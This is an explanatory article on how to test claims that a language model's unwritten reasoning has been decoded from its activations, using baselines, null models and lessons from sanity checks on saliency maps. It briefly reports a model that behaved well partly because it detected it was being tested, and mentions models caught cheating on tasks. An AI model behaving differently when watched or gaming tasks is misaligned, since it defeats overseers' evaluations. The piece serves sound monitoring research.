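# Baselines and Null Models for Claims of Recovered Latent Reasoning

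## What it means to decode a model's hidden reasoning

Decoding a language model's hidden reasoning means recovering the intermediate steps of its work from the numbers inside the network instead of from the text it writes. Language models often write out their steps before they answer, but they can also reach an answer with some or all of the steps unwritten. Interpretability researchers try to read those unwritten steps, and they increasingly report success.

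Reports of decoded reasoning are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what the model computed. A decoded series of steps can look right because the steps follow from the question, because the decoding tool generated them itself, or because the researcher searched so many places that the right numbers would turn up by chance. Researchers usually guard against these possibilities with baselines and null models, which apply the same procedure where the claimed reasoning cannot explain the result and measure the score it still gets.

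### Activations, layers and positions

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (a short number such as 30 is usually one token). It turns each token into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for each position in the text, using information from that position and the ones before it. Each new list is a vector called an activation. In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model used in many of these experiments because it takes little compute to run, each activation between layers has 768 numbers. The activations change with every prompt, while the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same, so researchers look at the activations to find out what the model is doing with a particular question.

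A language model predicts the next token from *h*, the final-layer activation at the current position. The output layer *W* is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax(*Wh*) gives a probability for every possible next token. An ordinary model picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs again. Only the chosen token is fed back into the first layer, though later positions can still draw on the activations at earlier ones.

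A readout is any procedure that turns activations into a claim about what the model is computing.

### Where the hidden reasoning might be

Latent reasoning means the intermediate steps towards an answer that a model computes in its activations but doesn't write out. Researchers claim to find it in two different settings.

One case is an ordinary language model that answers straight away. To answer "In which country was the author of Hamlet born?", a person would first identify Shakespeare, who appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the model does the same, its activations should contain a representation of Shakespeare. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yang and colleagues (2024) built a set of two-hop questions like this one and found that they could recover the middle item from the hidden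 representations.

How much of a model's reasoning happens this way is disputed. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should study the hidden path by default, and distinguishes it from the content of the written steps and the amount of step-by-step computation, which both tend to change along with it. Wang notes that on some tasks, replacing the written steps with meaningless filler preserves much of their benefit. This complicates decoding, because extra computation can help a model even when the extra tokens have no content to read.

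Ordinary models are also getting better at reasoning without writing it down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such systems possible to oversee are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. In one test of mathematics problems with no written working allowed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, against about 6 minutes for the models tested earlier, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*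 (2026) links the ability to better base models (ones that predict text more accurately) and to some changes of architecture, so it will probably keep growing. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, overseers have to rely more on readouts of its activations, and a false readout does more harm.

The other setting is a latent reasoning model, which is trained to feed its own activation vectors back as input in place of written reasoning. These models are convenient to study because it is obvious where to look for the unwritten steps. Most experiments use one of two designs, Coconut or CODI.

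Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which makes a small change to an ordinary language model. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. In this mode, instead of choosing a word, the model feeds its final-layer activation *h* back in as the next input, in place of a token embedding e(x). If the marker is at position *i*, the inputs are e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁ and so on, until a closing marker returns the model to words and it writes its answer. Each vector fed back in is a latent thought. The model first trains on worked solutions in plain text. At stage *k*, the researchers replace the first *k* written steps of each solution with *k* × *c* latent thoughts, where *c* is a number they choose (two for arithmetic), and they continue until no written steps remain. The training loss covers only the remaining text, not the question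 or the latent thoughts. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective therefore encourages latent thoughts to help predict what comes afterwards, not to compress the steps they replaced.

Like Coconut, CODI trains a model to reason in latent thoughts, but it uses self-distillation, in which one network is both teacher and student. The network learns two tasks together. In the teacher task it writes its reasoning in words before answering, and in the student task it runs through a series of latent thoughts instead. A further loss term pulls the student's activation at one key token, just before the answer, towards the teacher's activation at the same point. *CODI* (2025) gives the total loss as L = αL_teacher + βL_student + γL_KD, where KD stands for knowledge distillation, which means training one model to match another. At inference, CODI works much like Coconut, except that each activation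 passes through a small trained two-layer network before it re-enters the model.

Neither method ties a particular latent thought to a particular written step. Coconut trains its vectors to be useful for the text that follows, and CODI does its matching at a single token near the end. Any steps a readout finds in between are therefore evidence about what the model learned, since its designers did not specify them. Still, both methods learn from solutions in readable text, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, caution that this may be why the vectors are readable. A model that learned latent reasoning with less help from written language might be harder to interpret with the same tools.

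### Probes, the logit lens and verbalizers

The oldest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations. A researcher collects activations from many prompts, labels each one with the fact of interest (the result of the first step in a sum, say), and trains the classifier on these examples. The probe can then predict labels for new activations, usually with a probability. Probes can pick up information that has no obvious form in words. Wang cites work in which hidden states already carried information about whether an answer would be correct while the model was still writing its reasoning. But a probe only predicts the kind of label it was trained on, and whoever supplies the labels has to decide in advance what the hidden step might be.

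The logit lens needs no training. It passes an activation through the model's own output layer, as if the model were about to output a token at that point, and produces a ranked list of tokens. For a latent thought, this is the same softmax(*Wh*) as before. Coconut never does this calculation in latent mode, but a researcher can. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the lens misses ideas that take several tokens to express, because it shows only single tokens, and that it misses anything stored in directions that do not line up with the vocabulary.

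A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers, called activation oracles, to answer plain-English questions about the activations they receive. They tested one on a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, which had to steer the user towards a secret word ("tree") without saying it. Given the model's activations, the oracle produced the word. This is by far the most flexible kind of readout, since the researcher can ask any question. However, the oracle is a second language model that has its own knowledge and can do its own arithmetic. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text.

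### The Carmen problem

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI models on GSM8k-Aug, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and applied the logit lens to the models' latent thoughts. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and the task is to find how long she spends solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus over a weekend.

A trace is a sequence of reasoning steps, and a gold trace is one that the dataset supplies as correct. The gold trace here is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. A Coconut model built on GPT-2 Small answered 70 without writing out the steps. The lens gave the following output at the model's latent thoughts.

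| Latent thought | Top token | Some others in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | answer marker | 3, 10, 30 |
| 1 | 30 | 20, 300 |
| 2 | end-of-text marker | "whereas", "plus" |
| 3 | answer marker | 5, 8, 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 44, 4 |
| 5 | answer marker | 30, 332 |
| 6 | 70 | 74, 370 |

(The vector numbered 6 never actually goes back into the model, because the closing marker takes its place as the next input. Researchers number it with the rest.)

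People find examples like this convincing because the decoded numbers resemble the steps of a calculation. The numbers 3 and 10 are followed by their product, 30, then come 5 and 8 with their product, 40, then 30 again, and finally the total. Neither 30 nor 40 is in the question. But for three of the seven vectors, a formatting marker ranks above every number, and for latent thought 2, nothing that looks like arithmetic ranks highly. The example is also only an illustration, from a model that gets about a third of its test problems right.

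### What to compare it with

To get beyond "convincing", a researcher needs a test statistic: a single number, calculated from the data by a fixed rule, that goes up as the evidence for the claim gets stronger. Here is a simple one for Carmen. Take a trace, and count how many of its step results the lens ranks first at some latent thought, in the right order. Call the count T. For Carmen's gold trace the results are 30, 40 and 70, the lens ranks them first at latent thoughts 1, 4 and 6, and T is 3 out of 3. (A stricter version would leave out 70. The model gave that answer, so its appearance just beforehand is no great surprise.)

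Whether a T of 3 is high depends on the baseline, which is the score T has to exceed. A null model provides a principled baseline by keeping everything about the system or data except the claimed property, so that researchers can see what score arises without it. If the claim is that these vectors hold the steps of this problem, a suitable null keeps the network, the activations and the lens, but swaps in the trace of another problem. For example, a problem in the same dataset about Terry buying yogurt also has three steps in its gold trace: 2 × 30 = 60, 60 ÷ 4 = 15, 5 × 15 = 75. None of 60, 15 and 75 ranks first anywhere in Carmen's latent thoughts, so T is 0 with this null.

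One swap proves very little, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran this kind of comparison on more than a thousand problems, using five randomly chosen traces of matching length for each. They found the gold traces far more often than the random ones, which counts against the worry that the lens shows every number everywhere.

It doesn't address another problem, which is that someone who had only the text of the question, and no access to the model, would also write down 30, 40 and 70 and score 3. The readout has no advantage over that baseline. The logit lens partly avoids this problem because it is a fixed multiplication and cannot do sums, so if it ranks 30 first, the vector does point towards "30". That doesn't show that the model went on to use the 30, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational. A verbalizer can multiply 10 by 3 itself, so a 30 in its output may not come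 from the vector.

The choice of statistic matters about as much as the choice of null. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a looser rule than T, accepting a number anywhere in the lens's top ten. In another of their examples, Bailey starts with some money, receives 5 dollars a week for 8 weeks and ends up with 100, and the problem is to find how much she started with. The gold trace is 5 × 8 = 40, then 100 − 40 = 60. The model answered 140, apparently because it added instead of subtracting. By the rule for T, the lens shows one correct step of two, because 40 ranks first at latent thought 1 and 60 never ranks first. By the top-ten rule, the search found the whole gold trace, because 60 ranked sixth at the position where the model gave its wrong answer. The looser rule can detect steps that the model represents only weakly, but it can also credit the model with a solution it did not follow. Any null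 model has to use the same rule as the readout, or the comparison will be biased toward one of them.

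## Stating the claim and choosing the null models it must beat

Someone who reads "30, 40, 70" out of the Carmen model could be claiming any of four things, each stronger than the one before:

1. The information is readable. The logit lens can get 30, 40 and 70 out of the activations.
2. The trained model computed it. The network worked out 30 from 10 and 3, using something it learned in training.
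3. The named mechanism produced it. The model reached 30 by feeding latent thoughts back into itself, and would not have got there otherwise.
4. The answer depends on it. The model answered 70 because those latent thoughts held 30 and 40.

(Claims about ordinary language models often name no mechanism, in which case the third one drops out.)

The lens output for Carmen establishes only that the numbers are readable, and the rest of the claim could still be false. Multiples of ten are common in school arithmetic, so the network might have learned to favour 30 and 40 whenever a question contains numbers like 10 and 5, without multiplying anything. A model with the same training but no feedback loop might show the same numbers in the same places. The model might also get its 70 from the question in some other way, without using the 30 or the 40. This isn't the most likely explanation for Carmen,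 but the lens output alone can't rule it out.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe have better evidence that the model computed the steps. For each candidate step, they wrote three prompts that each changed one of the step's numbers, and checked whether the lens's top number changed to match. For example, if Carmen solves 4 crosswords instead of 3, the 30 should become 40. Across 460 suitable problems, they verified a complete trace for 67% of the correct answers from the GPT-2 version of Coconut when all three alterations had to work for every step, and for 93% when one per step was enough. A preference for round numbers alone is unlikely to pass the stricter test. The looser test is less convincing because the procedure tries other candidate steps when one fails, which gives it many chances to pass by luck.

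To find out whether the answer depends on the latent thoughts, researchers have to interfere with them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz et al., 2026) removed the latent thoughts from trained models and measured accuracy again. A Coconut model's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic, but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on a task of following links through a graph. Any trace decoded on the graph task would describe vectors that the model could do without. The arithmetic result shows only that the model needs the vectors, possibly for something other than the 30 that the lens finds there.

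*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division using Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The bottom rung is association (does A go along with B?), the middle is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top is the counterfactual (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. A probe that predicts from some layer whether a model will refuse a request shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes refusal. On this ladder, readability is an association. "The model answered 70 because of the 30" is a counterfactual about one problem, and an average effect over many problems isn't enough to establish it.

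### Where a correct-looking trace can come from

The prompt is the most obvious source. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues compared verbalizers with an ordinary language model that saw only the input text. On six sets of factual questions, the better of two verbalizers built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, and so did the same model without activations. Such a benchmark can't show that a verbalizer has extracted anything from the activations beyond what was in the input.

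Word embeddings and the architecture can also supply structure. A token's embedding carries information about the word before the first layer, and layers with random weights pass much of that information on.

The decoder may already contain the answer. Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer on facts about invented people, then gave it activations from a model that had never been exposed to those facts. The verbalizer still got some of them right, which it could only have done from its own training.

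A flexible search can succeed by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) recounts a well-known case from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, it found some that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The top-ten rule for the logit lens also leaves many chances for a lucky match, since seven vectors give up to 70 tokens per problem that could match a step.

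The last source is ordinary training on written solutions. Other researchers had taken a step-by-step alternation in CODI's decoded numbers as a sign of a hidden scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues found much the same alternation in a GPT-2 model that was trained to write out its steps and had no latent thoughts.

Each of these calls for a different null model. The table lists each null model with the weakest claim it could undermine, and a stronger claim must also beat every null model in the rows above it.

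| Claim | Rival source of the trace | Null model that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is readable | A flexible search | The same search after shuffling which trace goes with which problem |
| The information is readable | The decoder's own knowledge | The same decoder with no activations, or with activations from an unrelated prompt |
| The trained model computed it | The prompt | An input-only predictor, or text inversion (reconstructing the prompt from the activations and answering from that) |
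| The trained model computed it | Word embeddings and architecture | The same network with random weights, with or without its trained embeddings |
| The named mechanism produced it | Ordinary training on written solutions | A matched control model with the same training data but without the mechanism |
| The answer depends on it | Another route to the answer, with the decoded steps as a by-product | An equally large random change to the same activations |

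How much each row matters depends on the readout. The decoder's own knowledge, for example, is a bigger worry with a verbalizer than with the logit lens. Many of the nulls also need little compute. Méloux and colleagues point out that several take no more compute than one run of the network, so model size is rarely a good reason to leave them out.

### How hard the null should be to beat

Researchers often compare a readout with random guessing, which is usually too weak a baseline. Random guessing doesn't use the prompt, the embeddings, the architecture or the training, so a readout can beat it by drawing on any one of them. In one of Méloux and colleagues' experiments, probes on each layer of the language model BERT beat guessing by a wide margin but did not significantly beat probes on copies of BERT with random weights.

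The same problem has misled neuroscientists. Many studies reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, encode "action values", meaning how much reward an animal expects from each available action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and had nothing to do with the task. By chance, slightly under 10% of them should have passed the standard test, but 42% did. Simulated neurons that did encode action values passed at the same rate, so in this setup the test couldn't distinguish the two. The test assumed that trials were independent, but the firing rates and the action values both changed slowly over time, and two slowly changing quantities are often correlated by chance. A stricter method detected no action-value neurons in real recordings where earlier work had identified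 them. Latent thoughts aren't independent either, because the model computes each one from those before it, so a null that treats them as independent could fail in the same way.

A null model that removes too much is generally easy to beat. Aswal and colleagues included a plain GPT-2 with no training on the task, and its decoded tokens almost never matched a correct intermediate result. CODI beats it easily, but the plain GPT-2 lacks the feedback loop, the training on solutions and any ability at the task, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters. They also trained a control that followed Coconut's curriculum with fixed, learned tokens in place of the feedback loop, and its decoded tokens matched correct results more often than CODI's did.

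Dilgren and Wiegreffe's comparison with borrowed traces has a milder form of this problem. Among problems that the models answered correctly, their search found a gold trace in 65% to 93%, depending on the model, and the best of five traces from other problems in only 2% to 8%, even though taking the best of five helps the null a little. But for those figures, the search could take the numbers that go into a step straight from the question. Carmen's gold trace needs 10, 3, 5 and 8, which are all in her question. The trace from Terry's yogurt problem starts with 2 × 30, and neither number is in Carmen's question. The gold trace is therefore easier to find for a reason unrelated to the activations. When the search could not take numbers from the question, it found a gold trace in only 8% to 17% of correct answers for three of the four models.

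A tougher null would use Carmen's numbers but combine them wrongly, for example 10 × 8 = 80, 5 × 3 = 15, 80 + 15 = 95. If the search found such traces nearly as often as the gold ones, it would be detecting little more than the numbers in the question.

A null can also destroy too little for a given readout, so it has to suit the readout as well as the claim. Méloux and colleagues suggest a null that applies the same random rotation to all the activations. This leaves every distance and angle between them unchanged, so a linear probe retrained on the rotated activations would do about as well as before, and even a true claim couldn't beat the null. The same rotation is a useful null for the logit lens, though, because it breaks the match between directions in the activations and words in the vocabulary.

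### Four ways an explanation can fail

Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network. It should give the same answers as the network to a chosen set of questions, such as "what would the output be if this activation were different?" They score an explanation *e* by its average error:

L(*e*) = E[ D( *q*(network), Sₑ(*q*) ) ]

Here *q* ranges over the chosen questions, *q*(network) is the true answer, Sₑ(*q*) is the answer the explanation gives, and D measures how far apart the two are. The researcher also has to choose which explanations to consider, such as all linear probes or all ordered lists of tokens. The paper then separates four kinds of failure that people tend to lump together as "fragility".

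Estimation error comes from limited data and arbitrary choices, such as the random seed or the dataset. It also includes false positives from running many tests, as in the dead salmon study. A researcher who tries a probe at 20 layers with a 5% significance threshold should expect about one layer to pass even if there is nothing to find.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation under consideration has a high L. The logit lens is probably misspecified for one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models, a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B. The top ten tokens typically cover at least 90% of the lens's probability for their other three models, but this one requires the top 5,000. A ten-token list therefore omits much of the lens's output for this model's vectors, so failing to find reasoning steps in that list is weak evidence about whether the model reasons in steps.

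Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations reach the same lowest L, so we can't use the data to choose between them. The paper gives the example of a toy network with two pathways, either of which is enough to produce the output. The Bailey problem is a more familiar example. Under the top-ten rule, "it added" and "it subtracted" both count as found, though they can't both explain the model's answer of 140.

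The remaining failure is to claim something other than what was measured, as when someone measures how well a probe decodes a concept and reports that the network computes it. This seems common. For 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared what the method could establish with what the wording suggested. Roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The exact share depends on how strictly one reads verbs like "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

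Null models help with only some of this. Standard statistics can handle estimation error, and Méloux and colleagues think explicit nulls address much of the mismatch problem. But a trace could beat every null in the table and still be one of several that fit equally well. In those cases, they recommend reporting every explanation that fits, then narrowing the set by testing the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

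### If the readout only has to be useful

Some researchers would say that much of this is beside the point, because an explanation only needs to be useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. They now judge their work by proxy tasks, which are measurable and chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards safe AI. One of their examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour, partly because the model could detect that it was being tested. Without needing a complete account of the model, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that awareness from the activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

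Dilgren and Wiegreffe defend their decoded traces similarly. They note that written reasoning has helped people catch models cheating on tasks, even though it isn't always faithful to what a model does internally.

I think this is a good argument against always demanding proof of the strongest claim, but a baseline is still necessary.

If the claim is that a readout is useful, the baseline should test whether it does the job better than a simpler method. For example, the altered-prompt method verifies complete traces more often for correct answers than for wrong ones, by as much as 62 percentage points, so it could help flag errors. To show that it is useful for this, a researcher would compare it with simpler warning signs, such as the probability the model assigns to its own answer or an estimate of the problem's difficulty from its text alone.

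Nanda and colleagues also want comparisons of this kind. They advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only after those fail. They admit that researchers can easily fool themselves. Their team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler parts, and expected probes built on those parts to perform better on unfamiliar data. The probes mostly didn't, which the team discovered by using proxy tasks, after spending months improving technical scores and learning little from them.

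Joshi and colleagues add that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real one. A monitor that works because of a quirk in the test prompts may stop working in deployment, and a researcher who has ruled out the rival sources is more likely to foresee this. Méloux and colleagues do not apply their demands to exploration meant to generate hypotheses or to studies of what human users understand.

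## What saliency research learned from randomizing weights and labels

The practice of testing an explanation on a randomized network comes from research on image classifiers. A saliency map shows how much each pixel of an image mattered to a network's classification. The simplest kind plots the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the class score S would change with a small change to each pixel of the image x.

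Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a given network, so researchers often judged saliency methods by whether the maps looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They tried this by replacing the weights with random numbers, and separately by training on shuffled labels.

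### Random weights

Adebayo and colleagues used what they called cascading randomization. They randomized one more layer at each step, from the output layer towards the input, and redrew the saliency map each time. In separate runs they randomized a single layer and left the rest alone, with similar results. They tested Inception v3, a large classifier of ImageNet photographs, and smaller classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST).

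"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the maps by eye and with several measures. Rank correlation is high when the pixels have the same order of importance in both maps. The paper calculated it with and without signs, since a pixel can count for a class or against it. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small patches at the same place in both maps. The last measure compares histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each part of a picture.

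| Method | How it makes the map | After randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Plots ∂S/∂x | Changed |
| GradCAM | Combines the outputs of the last layer of image filters, weighted by their gradients | Changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the image | Outline stayed visible, signs scrambled |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages the gradient on the way from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the image | Outline stayed visible, signs scrambled |
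| Guided Backprop | Works like the gradient, but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Barely changed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backprop | Barely changed |

For a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, Guided Backprop gave practically the same map whether the weights were trained or entirely random. A doctor could therefore infer little from that map about what the network had learned about bones.

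Whether some of the other methods passed depended on the measure. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomization, but the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost immediately. The researchers judged that GradCAM passed, but by SSIM its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backprop's did.

### Shuffled labels

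For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labeled 7, and trained a model with the same architecture until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. It could only do this by memorizing the training examples, and on new images it did no better than guessing.

The gradient maps differed substantially from those of a properly trained network. Guided Backprop's maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence in favour. In the Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps, the signs changed but the digit's shape remained. Someone who saw only these maps could easily mistake them for explanations of a working classifier.

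This test removes less than random weights do. The network has still gone through training and has learned something about the images, but it has no chance to learn the true relation between image and label. The equivalent for the Carmen problem would be to retrain the Coconut model with each question paired with another question's solution. The model could still learn how solutions look and which numbers are common in them. If the logit lens went on showing 30 and 40 for Carmen, those numbers would be poor evidence that the original model had learned to work out the steps. The drawback is that the test needs a whole new training run, which is affordable for GPT-2 Small but not for a frontier model. (Swapping traces between problems without retraining, as in the comparison with Terry's yogurt, is much cheaper but tests something else.)

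### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no trained network, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backprop.

They explained the resemblance with a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter, with weights *w*, across the image. At each position a unit switches on if the filter's result is above zero, and the network's output *l* is the sum of the units that are on. For any pixel away from the border, the gradient is

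∂*l*/∂*x*ᵢⱼ = Σ *a*ᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ *w*ₖₘ, with *k* and *m* running from −1 to 1,

where *a* is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. In a plain area such as a clear sky, the pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. This happens with random weights too. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that something similar happens in deep networks.

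A saliency map that highlights edges looks convincing because the object in a photograph usually has clear edges, and the network should usually be relying on the object. A viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird sees an outline of the bird in the map. The decoded 30 and 40 in the Carmen problem are persuasive for much the same reason.

According to the analysis in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Guided Backprop essentially recovers part of the input image, regardless of the network's decision. In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested a wider family of methods that pass a modified signal back through the network in place of the gradient. All but DeepLIFT produced explanations that did not depend on the weights of the later layers.

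Several of these methods fail for a mathematical reason. They multiply together one matrix per layer, and none of the matrices has negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every vector to the same direction. The resulting saliency map therefore hardly depends on the class being explained. For example, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". This is good evidence that at least some of the failures are real and not artefacts of the test.

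### The dispute over signs and blank pixels

Adebayo and colleagues had first reported some of their results in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018) that Integrated Gradients appeared insensitive because of how the workshop paper measured similarity.

Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches its blank reference image, which is normally black. About 80% of the pixels in an MNIST picture are black, so any two maps of the same digit agree on most of their pixels, whatever the networks have learned. When the maps use absolute values, this agreement alone pushes their rank correlation close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the pixels that weren't black, the correlation after randomization fell to about 0.4, and when they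 kept the signs, it fell to 0.

Even the 0.4 correlation was not evidence of insensitivity. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same image by two unrelated random vectors, and the products had an average correlation of 0.424 because both contain the image. Adebayo and colleagues had calibrated their measures against pure noise, which gave scores near zero, but that is the wrong baseline for a method that multiplies by the image.

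The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues answered the criticism by reporting the correlation with and without signs. They accepted that the signed version drops to zero. Their remaining objection was that people look at the pictures, and in the pictures the bird is still there. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that visualizations need more work. Both sides seem to be right: the map does contain information about the network, mostly in its signs, and a viewer can easily miss it. (Sundararajan and Taly had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, but anyone can repeat their calculation.)

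Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the effect of multiplying by the input. On photographs, leaving out the multiplication cut the SSIM after randomization by almost half. They then ran the same check on a BERT model trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. Its explanations changed with the weights both with and without the multiplication, and the median similarity was close to zero. For text, researchers add up the scores across the numbers in a token's embedding, and the positive and negative scores largely cancel, so little of the input's structure survives. A method that fails on images may therefore pass on text, so researchers have to repeat the check for each kind of model.

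### Whether the task decides the result

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task can make a good method fail a randomization test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well highlight it too. The two maps then look alike even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the network.

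They put this in causal terms. The task influences both the network (through training) and the images used in the test, so it confounds the comparison. Their corrected test adds up the differences over several tasks:

Λ(*x*) = Σₜ [S(*x*; Mₜ) − S(*x*; M′)] · Pr(*t* | *x*)

Here S(*x*; M) is the saliency map for image *x* and network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task *t*, and M′ is a random network. The original check is the special case with only ordinary tasks.

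To show that this matters, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where a network that ignored the labels would use the wrong part of the image. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label was always the item from a particular group of five classes (here, the espresso). They trained a network to about 77% accuracy. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop each highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random one. Guided Backprop, which had failed the original check, therefore passed this one.

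Yona and Greenfeld show example pictures without similarity scores, and they designed their tasks to produce a difference. Their evidence refutes the claim that Guided Backprop's output doesn't depend on the network at all. It leaves open Sixt and colleagues' complaint about the later layers, because the tasks should also change what the early layers respond to. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they worry that nearly every method will pass this check once researchers apply it carefully, so it will no longer distinguish between methods.

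Someone testing a readout of hidden reasoning can use the espresso design. Carmen's question contains four useful numbers and an obvious way to combine them. A question with several irrelevant numbers would be a better test, because a source with no information about the solution would be less likely to produce the correct trace.

### What randomizing from the top leaves in place

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between randomization tests and occlusion tests. In an occlusion test, a researcher replaces the regions that a map ranks highest with blurred patches and measures how far the network's prediction falls. A good map should make it fall quickly. On ImageNet photographs, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods on this test but did worse under randomization.

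Part of their explanation is that the randomization check rewards noise. The formula for SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two matching patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are pure noise, the covariance is around zero and so is the whole score, which counts as a perfect result. Gradients in deep networks behave a lot like noise, so gradient methods get some of their good scores for free.

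Binder and colleagues also showed that randomizing a network from the top preserves much of its computation. They write the network as *g*(φ(*x*)), where φ is the lower part, with its trained weights, and *g* is the randomized upper part. If φ discards some part of the image, no choice of *g* can recover it. When they randomized everything above layer 12 of the VGG-16 network, the LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and not the surface of a lake. A faithful map should do this, because φ hadn't changed.

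Large activations also tend to stay influential. If two groups of activations of the same size are given random weights, and the values in one are at least ten times those in the other, the smaller activations have only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive result, by Binder and colleagues' formula. Some architectures preserve even more because their skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. In one such network, randomizing a single layer left the output scores strongly correlated with the original ones.

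Binder and colleagues conclude that the check can show whether randomization has any effect on an explanation, but can't rank the methods that pass. Several of these researchers had helped invent LRP, which had done poorly on the check. They also admit that occlusion tests are imperfect too, since the blurred images are unlike anything in the training data. The occlusion results alone wouldn't settle the matter, but the arguments about noise and φ don't depend on them and are difficult to dispute.

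### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the check. They first reversed the order, randomizing from the input upwards, which destroys φ immediately. In either direction, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance as soon as they randomized one layer. But SSIM generally fell faster when they started from the input, and the maps from methods that had seemed almost unaffected, including Guided Backprop, now changed with the weights.

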